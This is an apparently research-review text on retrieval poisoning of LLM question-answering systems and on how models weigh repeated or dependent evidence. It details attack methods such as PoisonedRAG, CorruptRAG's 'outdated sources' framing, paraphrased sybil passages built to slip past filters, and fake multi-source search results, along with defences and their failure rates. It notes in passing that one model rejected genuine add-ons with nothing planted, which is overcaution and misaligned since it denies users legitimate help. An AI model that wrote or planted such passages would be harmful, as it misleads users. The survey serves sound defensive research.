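The strongest models of late 2026 can discount dependent reports almost perfectly when the prompt describes the dependence in numbers. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) gave models six reports about a hidden yes-or-no fact, three from each of two sources. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. They varied the correlation between the errors of reports from the same source, from 0 (independent errors) to 1 (pure copies). The prompt stated all these quantities, so Bayes' rule gives an exact answer.

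Three agreeing reports from one source are worth 1.70 independent reports at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one if they are pure copies. Across 2,976 cases, Claude Opus 5.5's probability was off by more than 0.001 in only two, and GPT-6.1 Sol's in only one. Some other models gave the reports too much weight. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three pure copies as worth 2.9 independent reports, and two older open models, Qwen2.5 32B and Gemma 3 27B, treated them as worth 3.4 and 5.5. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight.

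Some of this gap may reflect how well the models did the arithmetic more than how they treated copies. Opus and Sol could reason before answering, while Haiku and Luna had that setting switched off. Haiku could still write out some working, and its exact answers fell from 375 to 75 out of 998 when a new prompt told it to give only the answer. The new prompt was run later, so the wording may not be the only cause of the drop.

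An instruction to count each source only once does not work equally well for every model. Shao and colleagues told the models to use the earliest report from each source and ignore the rest. This almost eliminated Haiku's error when the reports were pure copies. But it made Haiku, Opus and Sol less accurate when the reports erred independently, because it excluded good evidence. Opus and Sol lost accuracy by following the instruction exactly.

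In a further test, the prompt described the dependence only in words, using one of four levels. Opus came within 0.001 of the exact answer in 319 of 998 cases and Sol in 435, compared with all 998 for both models when they had the numbers. Opus overcounted slightly, treating three agreeing reports as worth 1.86 independent ones when the exact figure was 1.70. An exact match is hard when some of the numbers are missing, so the drop does not mean that the models had begun to ignore dependence.

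A model may identify a relevant fact and still not use it. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) gave 13 models 500 scenarios in which sources disagree, and changed one feature at a time. Changing whether the reports behind a claim rested on independent evidence shifted the models' choices by 70.2 points for GPT-5.4, 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7, 26.9 for Kimi K2.6 and only 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol.

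GPT-6 Sol may be able to recognise dependence despite its figure, and its successor, GPT-6.1 Sol, handled the numerical task almost perfectly. In Zhang and colleagues' scenarios, GPT-6 Sol relied heavily on the sources' past accuracy. Swapping the two sources' track records reversed its choice every time, so whether the sources were independent may have had little effect. Qwen3.8 27B identified the more accurate source 99.5% of the time, but swapping the records never changed its choices. Asking a model only whether two reports share an origin may therefore not show how it weighs them in an answer.

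In both experiments, the prompt states the origin of each report. Retrieved passages seldom come with such labels, and an attacker can supply false ones. The good results of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol show that these models can do the calculation when the prompt states how the reports depend on one another, but neither experiment tested how they treat five unlabelled passages that agree.

### Conflicts that the answer leaves out

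A reader that follows repeated text would do less harm if it also mentioned the other answer, but many models don't do this by default. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted two sentences into a collection of news articles, each giving a different name for the same role, such as the editor of an invented newspaper. They asked 12 models who held the role. GPT-5.2 gave a single name in all 2,400 trials with about 1,000 words of text, and gave both names in only 13 trials with about 25,000 words.

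The researchers prompted the models for "only the full name", which discourages a longer answer. When they removed that sentence in a smaller set of tests, the models reported more conflicts but still missed most of them. Each name appeared only once in this experiment. In earlier work from 2025, the same researchers found that models tend to give the name that the text repeats.

Models detect far more conflicts when the prompt asks them to look, and in Naphade's tests they then flagged the contradiction in at least 89.8% of cases. A user who asks only an ordinary question may receive the more frequent answer with no sign that any passage contradicted it.

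## How PoisonedRAG plants several false passages for one question

Zou and colleagues first posted PoisonedRAG in February 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security conference in August 2025. The attack produces one persuasive false passage for a question and then repeats the process, by default five times. It benefits from readers' tendency to follow repeated claims, but it isn't designed to create agreement among the passages, and repetition explains only part of its success.

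### The optimisation problem and its two conditions

Suppose there are M target questions. Let Rᵢ be the false answer chosen for question Qᵢ, D the collection and Γ the full set of planted passages, N for each question. The attacker wants the Γ that achieves

$$\max_{\Gamma} \; \frac{1}{M} \sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\text{Reader}(Q_i,\; E(Q_i;\, D \cup \Gamma)) = R_i\,\big]$$

Here E(Qᵢ; D ∪ Γ) is the set of k passages retrieved from the enlarged collection. The term in brackets is 1 if the reader gives the attacker's answer and 0 if it doesn't, so the average is the attack success rate.

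The attacker can't solve this problem directly because the usual method, adjusting the text step by step to raise the score, requires the reader's internal parameters, which the attacker doesn't have. Text tuned to one model may also fail on another. Zou and colleagues therefore replace the problem with two conditions that each passage must meet on its own. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks among the top k for its question. The generation condition is that a reader gives the false answer when this passage is the only one it receives.

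PoisonedRAG describes both conditions as necessary, but that is too strong for the second, the generation condition. A passage that fails to persuade the model on its own might still help to do so alongside others. The condition is better understood as a convenient test, since the attacker can run it on any available language model. The researchers expect a passage that passes the test to also be more persuasive when it appears with other passages.

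The two conditions can conflict. The text most similar to a question is the question itself, which contains no answer. Zou and colleagues resolve this by building each passage P from two parts joined end to end:

$$P = S \oplus I$$

Part I is meant to satisfy the generation condition. It presents the false answer as fact in about 30 words. A language model writes it, and the attacker discards any version that fails the test. GPT-4 needed between 1.2 and 2.7 attempts on average, depending on the dataset. Part S is meant to satisfy the retrieval condition. An attacker who knows nothing about the retriever uses the question itself as S. An attacker who has the retriever's parameters can instead search for word substitutions that raise the similarity score. This search took about 26 seconds per passage and tended to produce a string of odd words.

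The attacker runs the whole procedure N times to get N passages. No step compares the passages or checks that their details are consistent. The passages agree on the answer because each is written for the same target answer, and their wording differs because GPT-4's output is partly random. This is the simplest form of coordinated poisoning. Later attackers have deliberately written passages that seem to come from different authors.

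### Results on the models of 2024

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three standard sets of questions: Natural Questions (NQ), made up of real Google queries; HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts; and MS-MARCO, made up of Bing queries. Each set has a collection of between 2.7 and 8.8 million passages. They took 100 questions with short factual answers from each set and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer for each question. They planted five false passages per question, and the system retrieved five passages to answer it.

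When Google's PaLM 2 was the reader and the attacker did not know the retriever, the attack succeeded 97% of the time on NQ, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. Across all eight readers, including GPT-4 and several small open models, the success rate ranged from 88% to 99%. Knowing the retriever helped little, and on HotpotQA it lowered PaLM 2's success rate to 94%. The researchers suspect that the word substitutions sometimes damaged the passage's meaning, and that opening with the question may make a passage more persuasive.

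The size of the collection hardly mattered. In a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, the rates were 95%, 100% and 94%. This is expected, because a poisoned passage only has to outrank the unpoisoned passages closest to the question, however many others there are.

The comparison with simpler attacks shows why the passage needs both parts. Each attack in the table planted five passages per NQ question.

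| Content of each planted passage | Condition it aims to meet | Poison share | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Retrieval | 100% | 3% |
| Random characters tuned to the retriever | Retrieval | 99% | 1% |
| The false account alone | Generation | 48% | 69% |
| Characters tuned to make a model give the false answer | Generation | 0% | 2% |
| Question and false account (PoisonedRAG) | Both | 96% | 97% |

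The false account did fairly well without the question in front of it, because about half of the copies were still retrieved. On HotpotQA it succeeded every time, with a poison share of 99%, so adding the question was unnecessary there. On MS-MARCO the false account alone succeeded only 57% of the time. A prompt injection that included the question succeeded on 62% of NQ questions.

More elaborate systems lowered the rates but did not stop the attack. Self-RAG and CRAG, which assess the retrieved passages before or while using them, still gave the false answer to 73–87% of questions. An agent that chose its own search queries gave the false answer to 72% of NQ questions, 58% of HotpotQA questions and 52% of MS-MARCO questions.

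An operator would probably not have noticed the attack from ordinary use. The system retrieved a planted passage for only 0.3% of 1,000 NQ questions that the attacker had not targeted, and none of the answers changed.

Some of the attacks failed because GPT-4 avoided stating a falsehood outright when it wrote the passages. It set one false account in a "chemically-revised universe" and mentioned the ion's correct name, which the answering model then gave. The scoring was also flawed because it counted a success whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the reply. One such success was a reply in which GPT-4 said that John Williams wrote the music for *The Phantom of the Opera* in an alternate universe and that Andrew Lloyd Webber wrote it in ours. When the researchers checked the NQ replies by hand, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4 and rose from 97% to 98% for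 PaLM 2.

On average, 4.8 of the five retrieved passages were poisoned, a poison share of 96%. The planted passages had pushed the honest ones out of the retrieved set, so for most questions the reader had only its parametric knowledge to set against them. This suggests that the 97% figure doesn't measure how easily a few false passages defeat the truth, although it is often read that way. Korn (2026), in *Architecture Matters*, objects that a setup with five poisoned passages out of five doesn't test whether a model can reason about conflicting evidence at all.

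### Whether the false passages win by outnumbering the true ones

In another experiment, which comes closer to that question, Zou and colleagues kept the retrieved set at five passages and varied how many were poisoned. The table gives the attack success rate for an attacker who does not know the retriever.

| Poisoned passages among five | NQ | HotpotQA | MS-MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
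| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

The attack's success rate rises with every additional poisoned passage and is very high once four of the five are poisoned. On NQ and MS-MARCO the largest rise comes with the second passage, and on HotpotQA the steps are nearly equal. If the reader simply followed the majority, the success rate would instead be near zero with one or two poisoned passages and would jump at three.

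The success of a single poisoned passage is the most striking departure. Some of it is easy to explain, because the system answered only 70 of the 100 NQ questions correctly before the attack. But even if the poisoned passage succeeded on all 30 of the others, it must have overturned at least 18 of the 70 correct answers, despite being one passage in five. By the same reasoning, it overturned at least 34 of the 80 correct answers on HotpotQA.

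However, a single poisoned passage among five may compete with fewer than four correct ones. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini count how many of the top five passages supported the correct answer to each of 50 NQ questions when the collection was not poisoned. For most questions, fewer than three did. The rest were on a related subject but did not answer the question. If only passages that answer the question influence the model's output, one poisoned passage typically competes with at most two correct ones, and two poisoned passages can equal or outnumber them. This would explain why the second poisoned passage made such a difference on NQ.

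Zou and colleagues also tried to dilute the five false passages with honest ones by retrieving many more. With k = 50, only about 10% of the retrieved passages were false, yet the attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. A model that weighted all 50 passages equally would hardly ever have given the false answer. Planting more false passages raised the success rate further.

This is probably because the poisoned passages were more relevant and direct than the honest ones. Each opened with the user's exact question and then answered it in a sentence or two. HotpotQA questions typically require facts from two different articles, so an honest passage often contains only half of the answer. The 45 additional passages would then have added a lot of text but few competing answers. Chen, Zhang and Choi had found in 2022 that relevance alone can sway a reader model.

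A test by Zhang and colleagues supports this reading. They had GPT-4o-mini write five passages supporting the correct answer to each question and added these to the collection. They also planted a single PoisonedRAG passage per question and doubled the number of retrieved passages to ten. The attack success rate fell from 83% to 1% on HotpotQA, from 69% to 14% on NQ and from 69% to 17% on MS-MARCO.

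The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Zou and colleagues planted five passages and used PaLM 2, whereas Zhang and colleagues planted one and used GPT-4o-mini. Still, five passages that directly gave the right answer almost eliminated the attack, while 45 ordinary ones left it with a 41% success rate. The voting explanation therefore seems right in a limited form, in which the model tends to give the false answer when it has more support than the correct one among the passages that directly answer the question. The proportion of all retrieved passages that support the false answer is a poor guide to whether the attack will succeed. In practice, an operator can't add correct passages as a defence, because writing them requires knowing the correct answers.

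### Why the first defences failed

Besides enlarging the retrieved set, Zou and colleagues tested three defences, and the table shows the attack success rate under two of them.

| Dataset | No defence | Question reworded before retrieval | Exact duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 97% | 87% | 97% |
| HotpotQA | 99% | 93% | 99% |
| MS-MARCO | 91% | 79% | 91% |

The planted passages open with the question's original wording, so rewording the question should make them harder to retrieve. On MS-MARCO, rewording reduced their share of the retrieved passages from 89% to 70%, but a retriever that compares meanings still found most of them.

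Removing exact duplicates had no effect. The filter computed a hash of each passage, a short code that changes if even one character of the text changes, and deleted passages with the same hash. GPT-4 had written each false passage separately, so no two hashes matched. When the attacker did not know the retriever, all five passages opened with the same question. Comparing sentences instead of whole passages would have found this repetition, though an attacker could easily vary the opening.

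The third defence used perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, on the theory that planted passages would read strangely. But GPT-4 wrote them fluently, so any threshold that caught most of the poisoned passages also flagged a large fraction of the clean ones. Passages with an optimised opening were slightly easier to detect.

These defences check for side effects of the attack, such as a copied question or clumsy wording, and PoisonedRAG produced few of these. None of them checks whether the claims are true or where they came from.

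### CorruptRAG and the single poisoned passage

Zhang and colleagues considered it unrealistic to expect an attacker to plant five passages per question, because doing so takes effort and raises the risk of detection. Their own attack, CorruptRAG, plants only one. The passage again opens with the question, then mentions the correct answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the false answer as the latest finding. The attacker therefore has to know the correct answer, but can usually get it easily by asking the system beforehand.

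CorruptRAG has two versions, one of which fills in a fixed template. In the other, a language model rewrites the template as ordinary prose so that the false claim can also affect related questions. For example, a passage aimed at "What century do we live in?" might also mislead a model asked whether we live in the 19th century.

With one poisoned passage among five and GPT-4o-mini as the reader, CorruptRAG's template version succeeded on 97% of NQ questions, its rewritten version on 95%, and PoisonedRAG limited to one passage on 69%. Across four GPT models and three datasets, success rates ranged from 84% to 98% for CorruptRAG and from 52% to 83% for the reduced PoisonedRAG. *ToxicRAG*, which makes a similar comparison, notes that limiting PoisonedRAG to one document changes its usual setting, so these figures do not show it at full strength. Zhang and colleagues' 69% is also higher than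 the 48% that Zou and colleagues found for one passage in five, but Zhang and colleagues used a different reader and had a language model judge the replies.

The five additional correct passages that nearly stopped PoisonedRAG had much less effect on CorruptRAG. CorruptRAG's success rate stayed between 72% and 81% on the three datasets, although the retrieved set now normally contained at least five passages that contradicted its false answer.

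CorruptRAG's false passage differs in that it explains the disagreement in advance, stating that many sources give the other answer and that they are out of date. If the reader model relies on this claim, the number of those sources is no reason to prefer their answer, and each additional honest passage fits the false explanation.

This exploits the habit of preferring the newest figure, which is often correct. But the reader should also check whether the fact can change. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a passage claiming that, according to the latest data, Brazil, not Uruguay, hosted and won the first World Cup. The tournament was held in 1930, so no new data could change its result, but GPT-4o-mini still answered Brazil.

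Filtering out suspicious words would not solve the problem, because the success rate stayed at or above 90% when any one of "outdated", "incorrect", "latest" or "correct" was deleted from the template. Filtering out instructions does not solve it either. When Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini look for instructions in the NQ passages, it caught 95% of prompt injections but only 10% of CorruptRAG passages, and it wrongly flagged about 20% of the honest passages in the CorruptRAG test.

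Newer reader models are still vulnerable. Korn tested GPT-5-mini, a small reasoning model, on 921 NQ questions with ten retrieved passages, at least one of which contained the correct answer before the attack. Of the questions the system answered correctly without poisoning, the rewritten version of CorruptRAG succeeded on 81.9%. A false passage that only stated the wrong answer succeeded on 49.3% when the retriever found it, so most of CorruptRAG's advantage came from its content rather than better retrieval. Korn also tested a system that lets the model write code to search and compare about 2,600 passages on the topic. It still gave the false answer to 24.4% of the questions it had previously answered correctly. A later benchmark that Korn cites found markedly higher resistance in systems based on Claude.

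Chang, Li and colleagues reach the same result with a different method in *One Shot Dominance*. They also poison a single document. According to *ToxicRAG*, their passage relies on a fabricated chain of evidence and an appeal to authority.

### What a count can and cannot stop

These single-passage attacks defeat any defence that relies on detecting a suspicious group of passages, because they plant only one. They also show that a majority of unpoisoned passages gives limited protection when the reader model receives all the retrieved passages together, because the one false passage can change how the model interprets the others.

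A system can limit the effect of CorruptRAG's claim that other sources are outdated by having the reader answer from each passage separately and then counting the answers. The claim then affects only the answer from the passage that contains it, so CorruptRAG gets one vote. But repetition becomes more valuable to the attacker, because each PoisonedRAG passage that the retriever returns adds another vote.

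How many such votes a system can withstand depends on the method of counting. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a defence with a mathematical guarantee, considers all the groups of n passages that it can form from a retrieved set of k. If at most ε passages are poisoned, the guarantee requires that more than half of the groups contain none of them:

$$\binom{k-\varepsilon}{n} > \frac{1}{2}\binom{k}{n}$$

With ten passages in groups of three, one poisoned passage leaves 84 of the 120 groups clean. Two poisoned passages leave 56, which is just under half, so the guarantee no longer applies. Smaller groups tolerate more poisoning, and with groups of one, the guarantee applies as long as most of the passages are clean.

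A clean group may also contain no answer. For most questions, Zhang and colleagues found fewer than three unpoisoned passages in the top five that supported the correct answer. If the system ignores passages that give no answer, an attacker who gets three poisoned passages into the retrieved set would win the vote on most of those questions.

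## Poisoned passages written to look like independent sources

PoisonedRAG's false passages differ in wording only by chance. In *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (July 2026), Lee and Kim present an attack that varies the wording deliberately. They call it polymorphic sybil poisoning because one party poses as many, as in a Sybil attack, and its passages take many forms.

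### Writing and checking the passages

For each question, a small language model (Llama 3.1 8B) writes six passages of about 100 words that support the same false answer, and paraphrases them so that they share few words. Lee and Kim measure the overlap between two passages A and B with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of words that appear in both by the number that appear in either:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

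The score is the number of distinct words two passages share, divided by the number of distinct words in the two combined. Identical passages score 1. Two passages with 100 distinct words each, 50 of them shared, score 50/150, or 0.33. The average within Lee and Kim's groups was 0.32, and the maximum was 0.60. The passages differ more in wording than in evidence because the paraphrases all start from one template.

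A second model, Qwen2.5 72B, then judges which answer each passage supports. The researchers discard a group if three or more of its six passages support only the correct answer. This check is lenient, since a group can pass with two such passages. The final round of checks removed about 5% of the groups and left 2,982, each for one question from NQ or HotpotQA. When the researchers read 100 of these groups, 76 met a strict standard of support for the false answer. The attack succeeded 3.6 percentage points more often on those 76, averaged over five reader models, so the overall results slightly understate how often well-written groups succeed.

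### Six copies against six varied passages

Lee and Kim fixed the retrieved set to study how a reader model handles conflicting passages after retrieval. The set always held ten passages: six poisoned, two supporting the correct answer, and two fillers from the same search. They asked Qwen2.5 72B the same 500 questions twice, once with varied poisoned passages and once with near-identical ones.

| Six poisoned passages | Correct answer | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other wrong answer |
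|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-identical copies | 16.4% | 4.0% | 38.2% | 41.4% |
| Varied wording | 19.2% | 22.8% | 30.8% | 27.2% |

Varied wording raised the attack success rate by 18.8 points (95% confidence interval 15.4 to 22.4). The copies led the reader to give fewer correct answers than the varied passages did, but they seldom led it to give the answer the attacker wanted.

The 4.0% success rate is surprisingly low, given how strongly copies influenced models in earlier experiments. Those experiments mostly made the model choose between two answers or judge a single claim, whereas here it could answer anything or decline.

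A flaw in the copied text may also explain the result. In about a third of the groups in an earlier pool, the passages mostly supported a different wrong answer from the intended one, and Lee and Kim changed the recorded target to match. If a copied passage has this flaw, or words the false answer in a way the scoring misses, all six copies share the problem, whereas some of six varied passages would probably still name the target. The experiment can't distinguish this explanation from the more interesting one, that the reader gives text less weight because it is duplicated.

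The comparison also covers only one reader and the most extreme kind of copying. PoisonedRAG's passages already vary somewhat, so an attacker who switched from them to polymorphic passages would probably gain less than 18.8 points.

### What the attack success rate leaves out

Lee and Kim classify every output as one of four outcomes: the correct answer, the attacker's answer, an abstention such as "Unknown", or some other answer, which they call drift. The table gives results for five readers on all 2,982 questions, with the same mix of six poisoned, two correct and two filler passages. It also gives each reader's accuracy with ordinary retrieval and no poisoning.

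| Reader | Correct, no poisoning | Correct | Attacker's answer | Abstention | Other wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 46.7% | 18.9% | 21.2% | 36.0% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 46.4% | 14.6% | 17.4% | 48.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 44.9% | 18.4% | 21.0% | 19.5% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.9% | 13.9% | 22.2% | 42.8% | 21.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.6% | 12.3% | 16.1% | 48.3% | 23.3% |

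The attack succeeds only about one time in five, but poisoning also removes many correct answers without producing the attacker's answer. Each reader stopped giving the correct answer to between 70% and 78% of the questions it had answered correctly without poisoning. Only 27% to 38% of these lost answers became the attacker's answer, and the rest became abstentions or other wrong answers. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, gave the attacker's answer to 21.0% of the questions it had previously got right and abstained on 46.4%. It makes sense to count abstentions and false answers separately, because an abstention usually does less harm by letting the user know to look elsewhere.

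Lee and Kim also point out that abstentions and drift made up 47% to 66% of outputs when the poisoned passages had to compete for places in the retrieved set. This is weak evidence of hidden damage, because the same two outcomes made up 52% to 71% of outputs before the attack. The question-by-question comparison is more convincing.

Their comparison of Qwen2.5 72B with GPT-OSS 120B needs similar care, because much of the difference may come from a limit on output length. The attack success rates were almost equal, but GPT-OSS's drift rate was 17 points higher and its abstention rate 17 points lower. Between 14% and 23% of its outputs ran into the limit, and the scoring counts these cut-off outputs as drift.

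### Why a six-to-two majority did not settle the answer

In this test, 60% of the passages were poisoned, and three times as many passages supported the false answer as the correct one. The readers gave the false answer only 1.1 to 1.6 times as often as the correct one, and most outputs gave neither answer. If they had chosen the answer with the most supporting passages, they would have given the false one nearly every time.

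Parametric knowledge probably helped the readers answer correctly, and some of the poisoned passages supported the false answer poorly. Four of the five readers also abstained more often than they had without poisoning, apparently because the passages conflicted. The number of poisoned passages may still matter a great deal, but Lee and Kim did not vary the mix of passages, so their test cannot show how the outcomes would change with three poisoned passages or eight.

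PoisonedRAG succeeded far more often at the same poison share, on 78% to 84% of questions when three of five passages were poisoned. Part of the gap comes from scoring, because Lee and Kim require the whole answer to match and PoisonedRAG does not. But when Lee and Kim tried a more lenient rule, the results of their before-and-after comparison changed by at most 2 points, so strict matching can explain only a little of the gap.

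The option to abstain probably matters more. Lee and Kim's prompt includes a worked example whose correct answer is "Unknown". PoisonedRAG's prompt also lets the reader say "I don't know", but gives no such example.

The passages also differ. PoisonedRAG's attacker opens each passage with the user's question and tests whether the passage alone persuades a model, whereas Lee and Kim's second model only checks which answer a passage supports. Lee and Kim's test also guarantees two passages that support the correct answer, which an ordinary search may not find. The two studies used different reader models too, and neither team changed these features one at a time, so the size of each effect is unknown.

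### What filters catch

Lee and Kim also tested whether simple filters could find the groups. One filter uses word overlap. The other flags passages whose embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent their meaning, are too similar. The last column gives the share of honest passage pairs on the same topic that a filter wrongly flagged.

| Filter and threshold | Groups of copies flagged | Varied groups flagged | Honest pairs flagged |
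|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap, 0.60 or more | 100% | 0% | Not reported |
| Embedding similarity, 0.90 or more | 100% | 98.6% | 12.1% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.95 or more | 100% | 85.8% | 1.8% |
| Embedding similarity, 0.99 or more | 100% | 2.0% | 0.2% |

The split for word overlap is perfect largely because an earlier step had already removed groups with an overlap above 0.60. It still shows that an attacker who knows the approximate threshold can write passages that stay below it.

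Embedding similarity is harder to evade, because passages that support the same answer to the same question remain close in meaning. But this is also true of honest passages. Ten passages form 45 pairs, so if all ten were honest and on one topic, a filter with a false alarm rate of 1.8% would wrongly flag about 0.8 pairs per question on average. At the 0.90 threshold, it would flag more than five pairs.

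A perplexity filter flagged 99.0% of the varied groups, but this figure means little without a false alarm rate, because a filter that flagged all fluent text would do just as well.

Li, Guo and Xu (2026), in *Consistency Is the Attack Surface*, measured how much such false alarms reduce accuracy. Their filter, CoordGuard, removes groups of passages that are close both to one another and to the question, then passes the rest to the reader model. They planted three poisoned passages per NQ question and retrieved five passages, with Qwen2.5 7B as the reader. When at least one poisoned passage was retrieved, the filter cut attack success from 57.6% to 16.7%. But it also removed groups of honest passages, and accuracy without an attack fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. A more cautious setting kept accuracy at 31.5% but let 33.1% of attacks succeed.

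The stricter filter often blocked the attacker's answer without restoring the correct one. Of the questions on which the attack had worked, 21.0% got the correct answer with the filter on, 12.2% still got the attacker's answer, and 60.8% got some third answer. If only attack success were reported, most of these third answers would count as successes for the defence.

### Whether variety persuades or only disguises

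Varied passages might succeed because they mislead the reader model more often or because filters miss them. Li and colleagues' results favour the first explanation, at least when the passages differ in their reasons as well as their wording. When three passages supported the same false answer with unrelated evidence, attack success on the undefended reader rose from 55.8% to 67.8%. CoordGuard still limited attack success to about 14%, because every passage mentioned the subject of the question and so remained close to the question.

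Li and colleagues also varied the number of poisoned passages while keeping the question and the honest evidence the same. The reader gave the false answer on 6.4% of questions with no poisoned passage, 48.4% with one, 54.3% with two and 57.8% with three. The first passage added 42 percentage points, and the next two together added 9.4.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Divide and Doubt*, found the opposite pattern for wording. Their attack plants five passages per question. Four support the false answer in different document styles and framings, with limits on how much their wording can overlap. The fifth casts doubt on the evidence for the correct answer without naming that answer, then reports a later check that favours the false one. This passage resembles CorruptRAG's claim that other sources are outdated.

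Removing the overlap limits hardly changed success against an undefended Qwen2.5 7B, which was 93.0% with the limits and 94.8% without. Against two defences that group similar passages and filter out suspicious ones, removing the limits lowered success from 43.6% to 26.5%, so the varied wording helped the passages get past these defences. It may also have made them more persuasive, but success against the undefended model was already too high to rise much. The test also did not compare the passages with copies, because they kept their planned differences in style without the limits.

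The doubting passage affected persuasion more. Replacing one supporting passage with it raised average success by 6 to 7 percentage points across three readers and nine systems, most of which had defenses. Among groups that included the doubting passage, average success rose from 52.8% with two passages to 64.7% with five.

An attacker can also spread support for a false answer across several passages so that each looks less suspicious. In Pereira, Maia and Praça (2026), *Micro-Collaborative Poisoning*, only about 24 words of each 120-word passage promote the false answer. One passage blurs the difference between the right and wrong answers, another assumes the wrong one is true, and a third states it briefly. The researchers tested five such passages per question in 108 system configurations. Retrieving five passages instead of two raised attack success by 7.6 points on average and made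 the systems abstain less often, probably because more of the planted passages appeared together.

Adding a second, clean copy of the database lowered attack success by 8.4 points, but poisoning that copy too raised it by 11.0 points. Attack success was therefore only about 2.6 points higher with two poisoned databases than with one poisoned database and no second copy. The experiment did not compare the divided roles with five passages that all did the same job, so it does not show how much dividing the roles contributes.

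*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested search assistants by planting fake search results that recommended an attacker's product or service. With Gemini 3 Flash, repeating one institutional source up to three times left the attack's success rate roughly the same. When the fake results appeared to come from different kinds of source, such as an institution, a news site and a forum, the success rate rose from 39% with one result to 55% with two and 77% with three, or 30% of a page of ten. The repeated and varied results also differed in content, so variety may not be the only cause.

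The researchers also tested a chain of sources, in which a review cited a fake authority and a forum post cited both. Although this dependence was visible in the text, the chain succeeded on 37.2% of tasks across 13 models, compared with 24.8% for three sources that did not cite one another. The fake authority may account for some of this advantage.

The choice of model mattered more than either strategy. Attacks with three apparently independent sources succeeded on 72.7% of tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, 2.3% with GPT-5.4-mini and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which often flagged the planted results as possibly coordinated.

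Resistance on one task did not carry over to another. The researchers asked models which add-on to install for OpenClaw, an AI assistant, and planted three sources that agreed on an invented one. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten cases and supplied the install command. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused every time, but it also rejected OpenClaw or its genuine add-ons in eight of the ten cases when nothing was planted.

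## How many poisoned passages reach the reader in practice

In many of the tests described so far, at least half of the retrieved passages given to the reader were poisoned. Whether an attacker can reach that share in other settings depends on how many honest passages answer the question, how the retriever ranks them against the planted ones, and how many passages the attacker can plant.

### What sets the poison share

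Suppose an attacker plants N passages for a question that H honest passages also answer. If all of them match the question equally well and outrank everything else, each has the same chance of a place in the retrieved set. The expected poison share is then

$$\frac{N}{N+H}$$

as long as N + H is at least k. Take N = 5 and k = 5, and compare two questions. Michael Jordan's birth year is well covered, with perhaps 45 honest passages that give it. The year a village library opened might appear in only one.

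| | Jordan's birth year | Village library |
|---|---|---|
| Honest passages that answer the question | 45 | 1 |
| Expected poison share, equal ranking | 10% | 83% |
| Chance that at least three of the five are poisoned | 0.5% | 100% |
| Poison share if the planted passages rank first | 100% | 100% |

If planted and genuine passages ranked equally, the attacker would need 45 planted passages to expect to fill half of the places on the Jordan question, and five would almost never win a majority. But there is a 42% chance that at least one of five planted passages would reach the top five, which may be enough for an attack like CorruptRAG that relies on a single passage.

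Good coverage of a topic gives no protection if the planted passages rank above all the genuine ones. PoisonedRAG's passages often do, because they open with the user's question.

The poison share can also understate the attacker's advantage when k is larger. With k = 10, the retrieved set for the library question would contain the five planted passages, the honest one and four that don't answer the question. The poison share falls from 83% to 50%, but five passages still support the false answer and only one supports the true answer.

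### A benchmark that varied the coverage

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when more passages give the right answer. It compared 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard question sets, with GPT-4o-mini as the reader and k = 5. Seven of the attacks are designed to produce a specific false answer, and the other six are designed to make the system refuse to answer.

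The researchers then made two expanded versions of each set by having GPT-4o-mini write 5 or 30 new passages supporting the correct answer to each of the 100 target questions. Each new passage opened with the question, which removed the planted passages' usual advantage in the ranking. This added only 500 or 3,000 passages to a collection of millions, so it increased coverage of the target questions with almost no change in the collection's size.

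The table gives the poison share, followed by the attack success rate, on NQ with five planted passages per question.

| Attack | Original set | 5 correct passages added | 30 correct passages added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 96% / 62% | 48% / 11% | 19% / 3% |
| CorruptRAG, template | 86% / 89% | 7% / 14% | 0% / 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten | 95% / 88% | 40% / 50% | 17% / 20% |
| Prompt injection | 91% / 94% | 20% / 16% | 8% / 8% |

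In PoisonedRAG, the poison share was close to what the simple formula predicts. With five competing passages, the formula predicts 50%, and the measured shares across the five question sets were 44% to 57%. With thirty, it predicts 14%, and the measured shares were 12% to 27%.

The template version of CorruptRAG failed on the expanded sets mainly because the retriever seldom returned its passages. Their fixed wording about outdated sources probably matches a question less closely than a passage about the question's subject. The rewritten version's passages ranked much higher, and with five correct passages added, it succeeded far more often than PoisonedRAG, at a slightly lower poison share. On MS-MARCO, it still succeeded on 44% of questions after the researchers added 30 correct passages per question.

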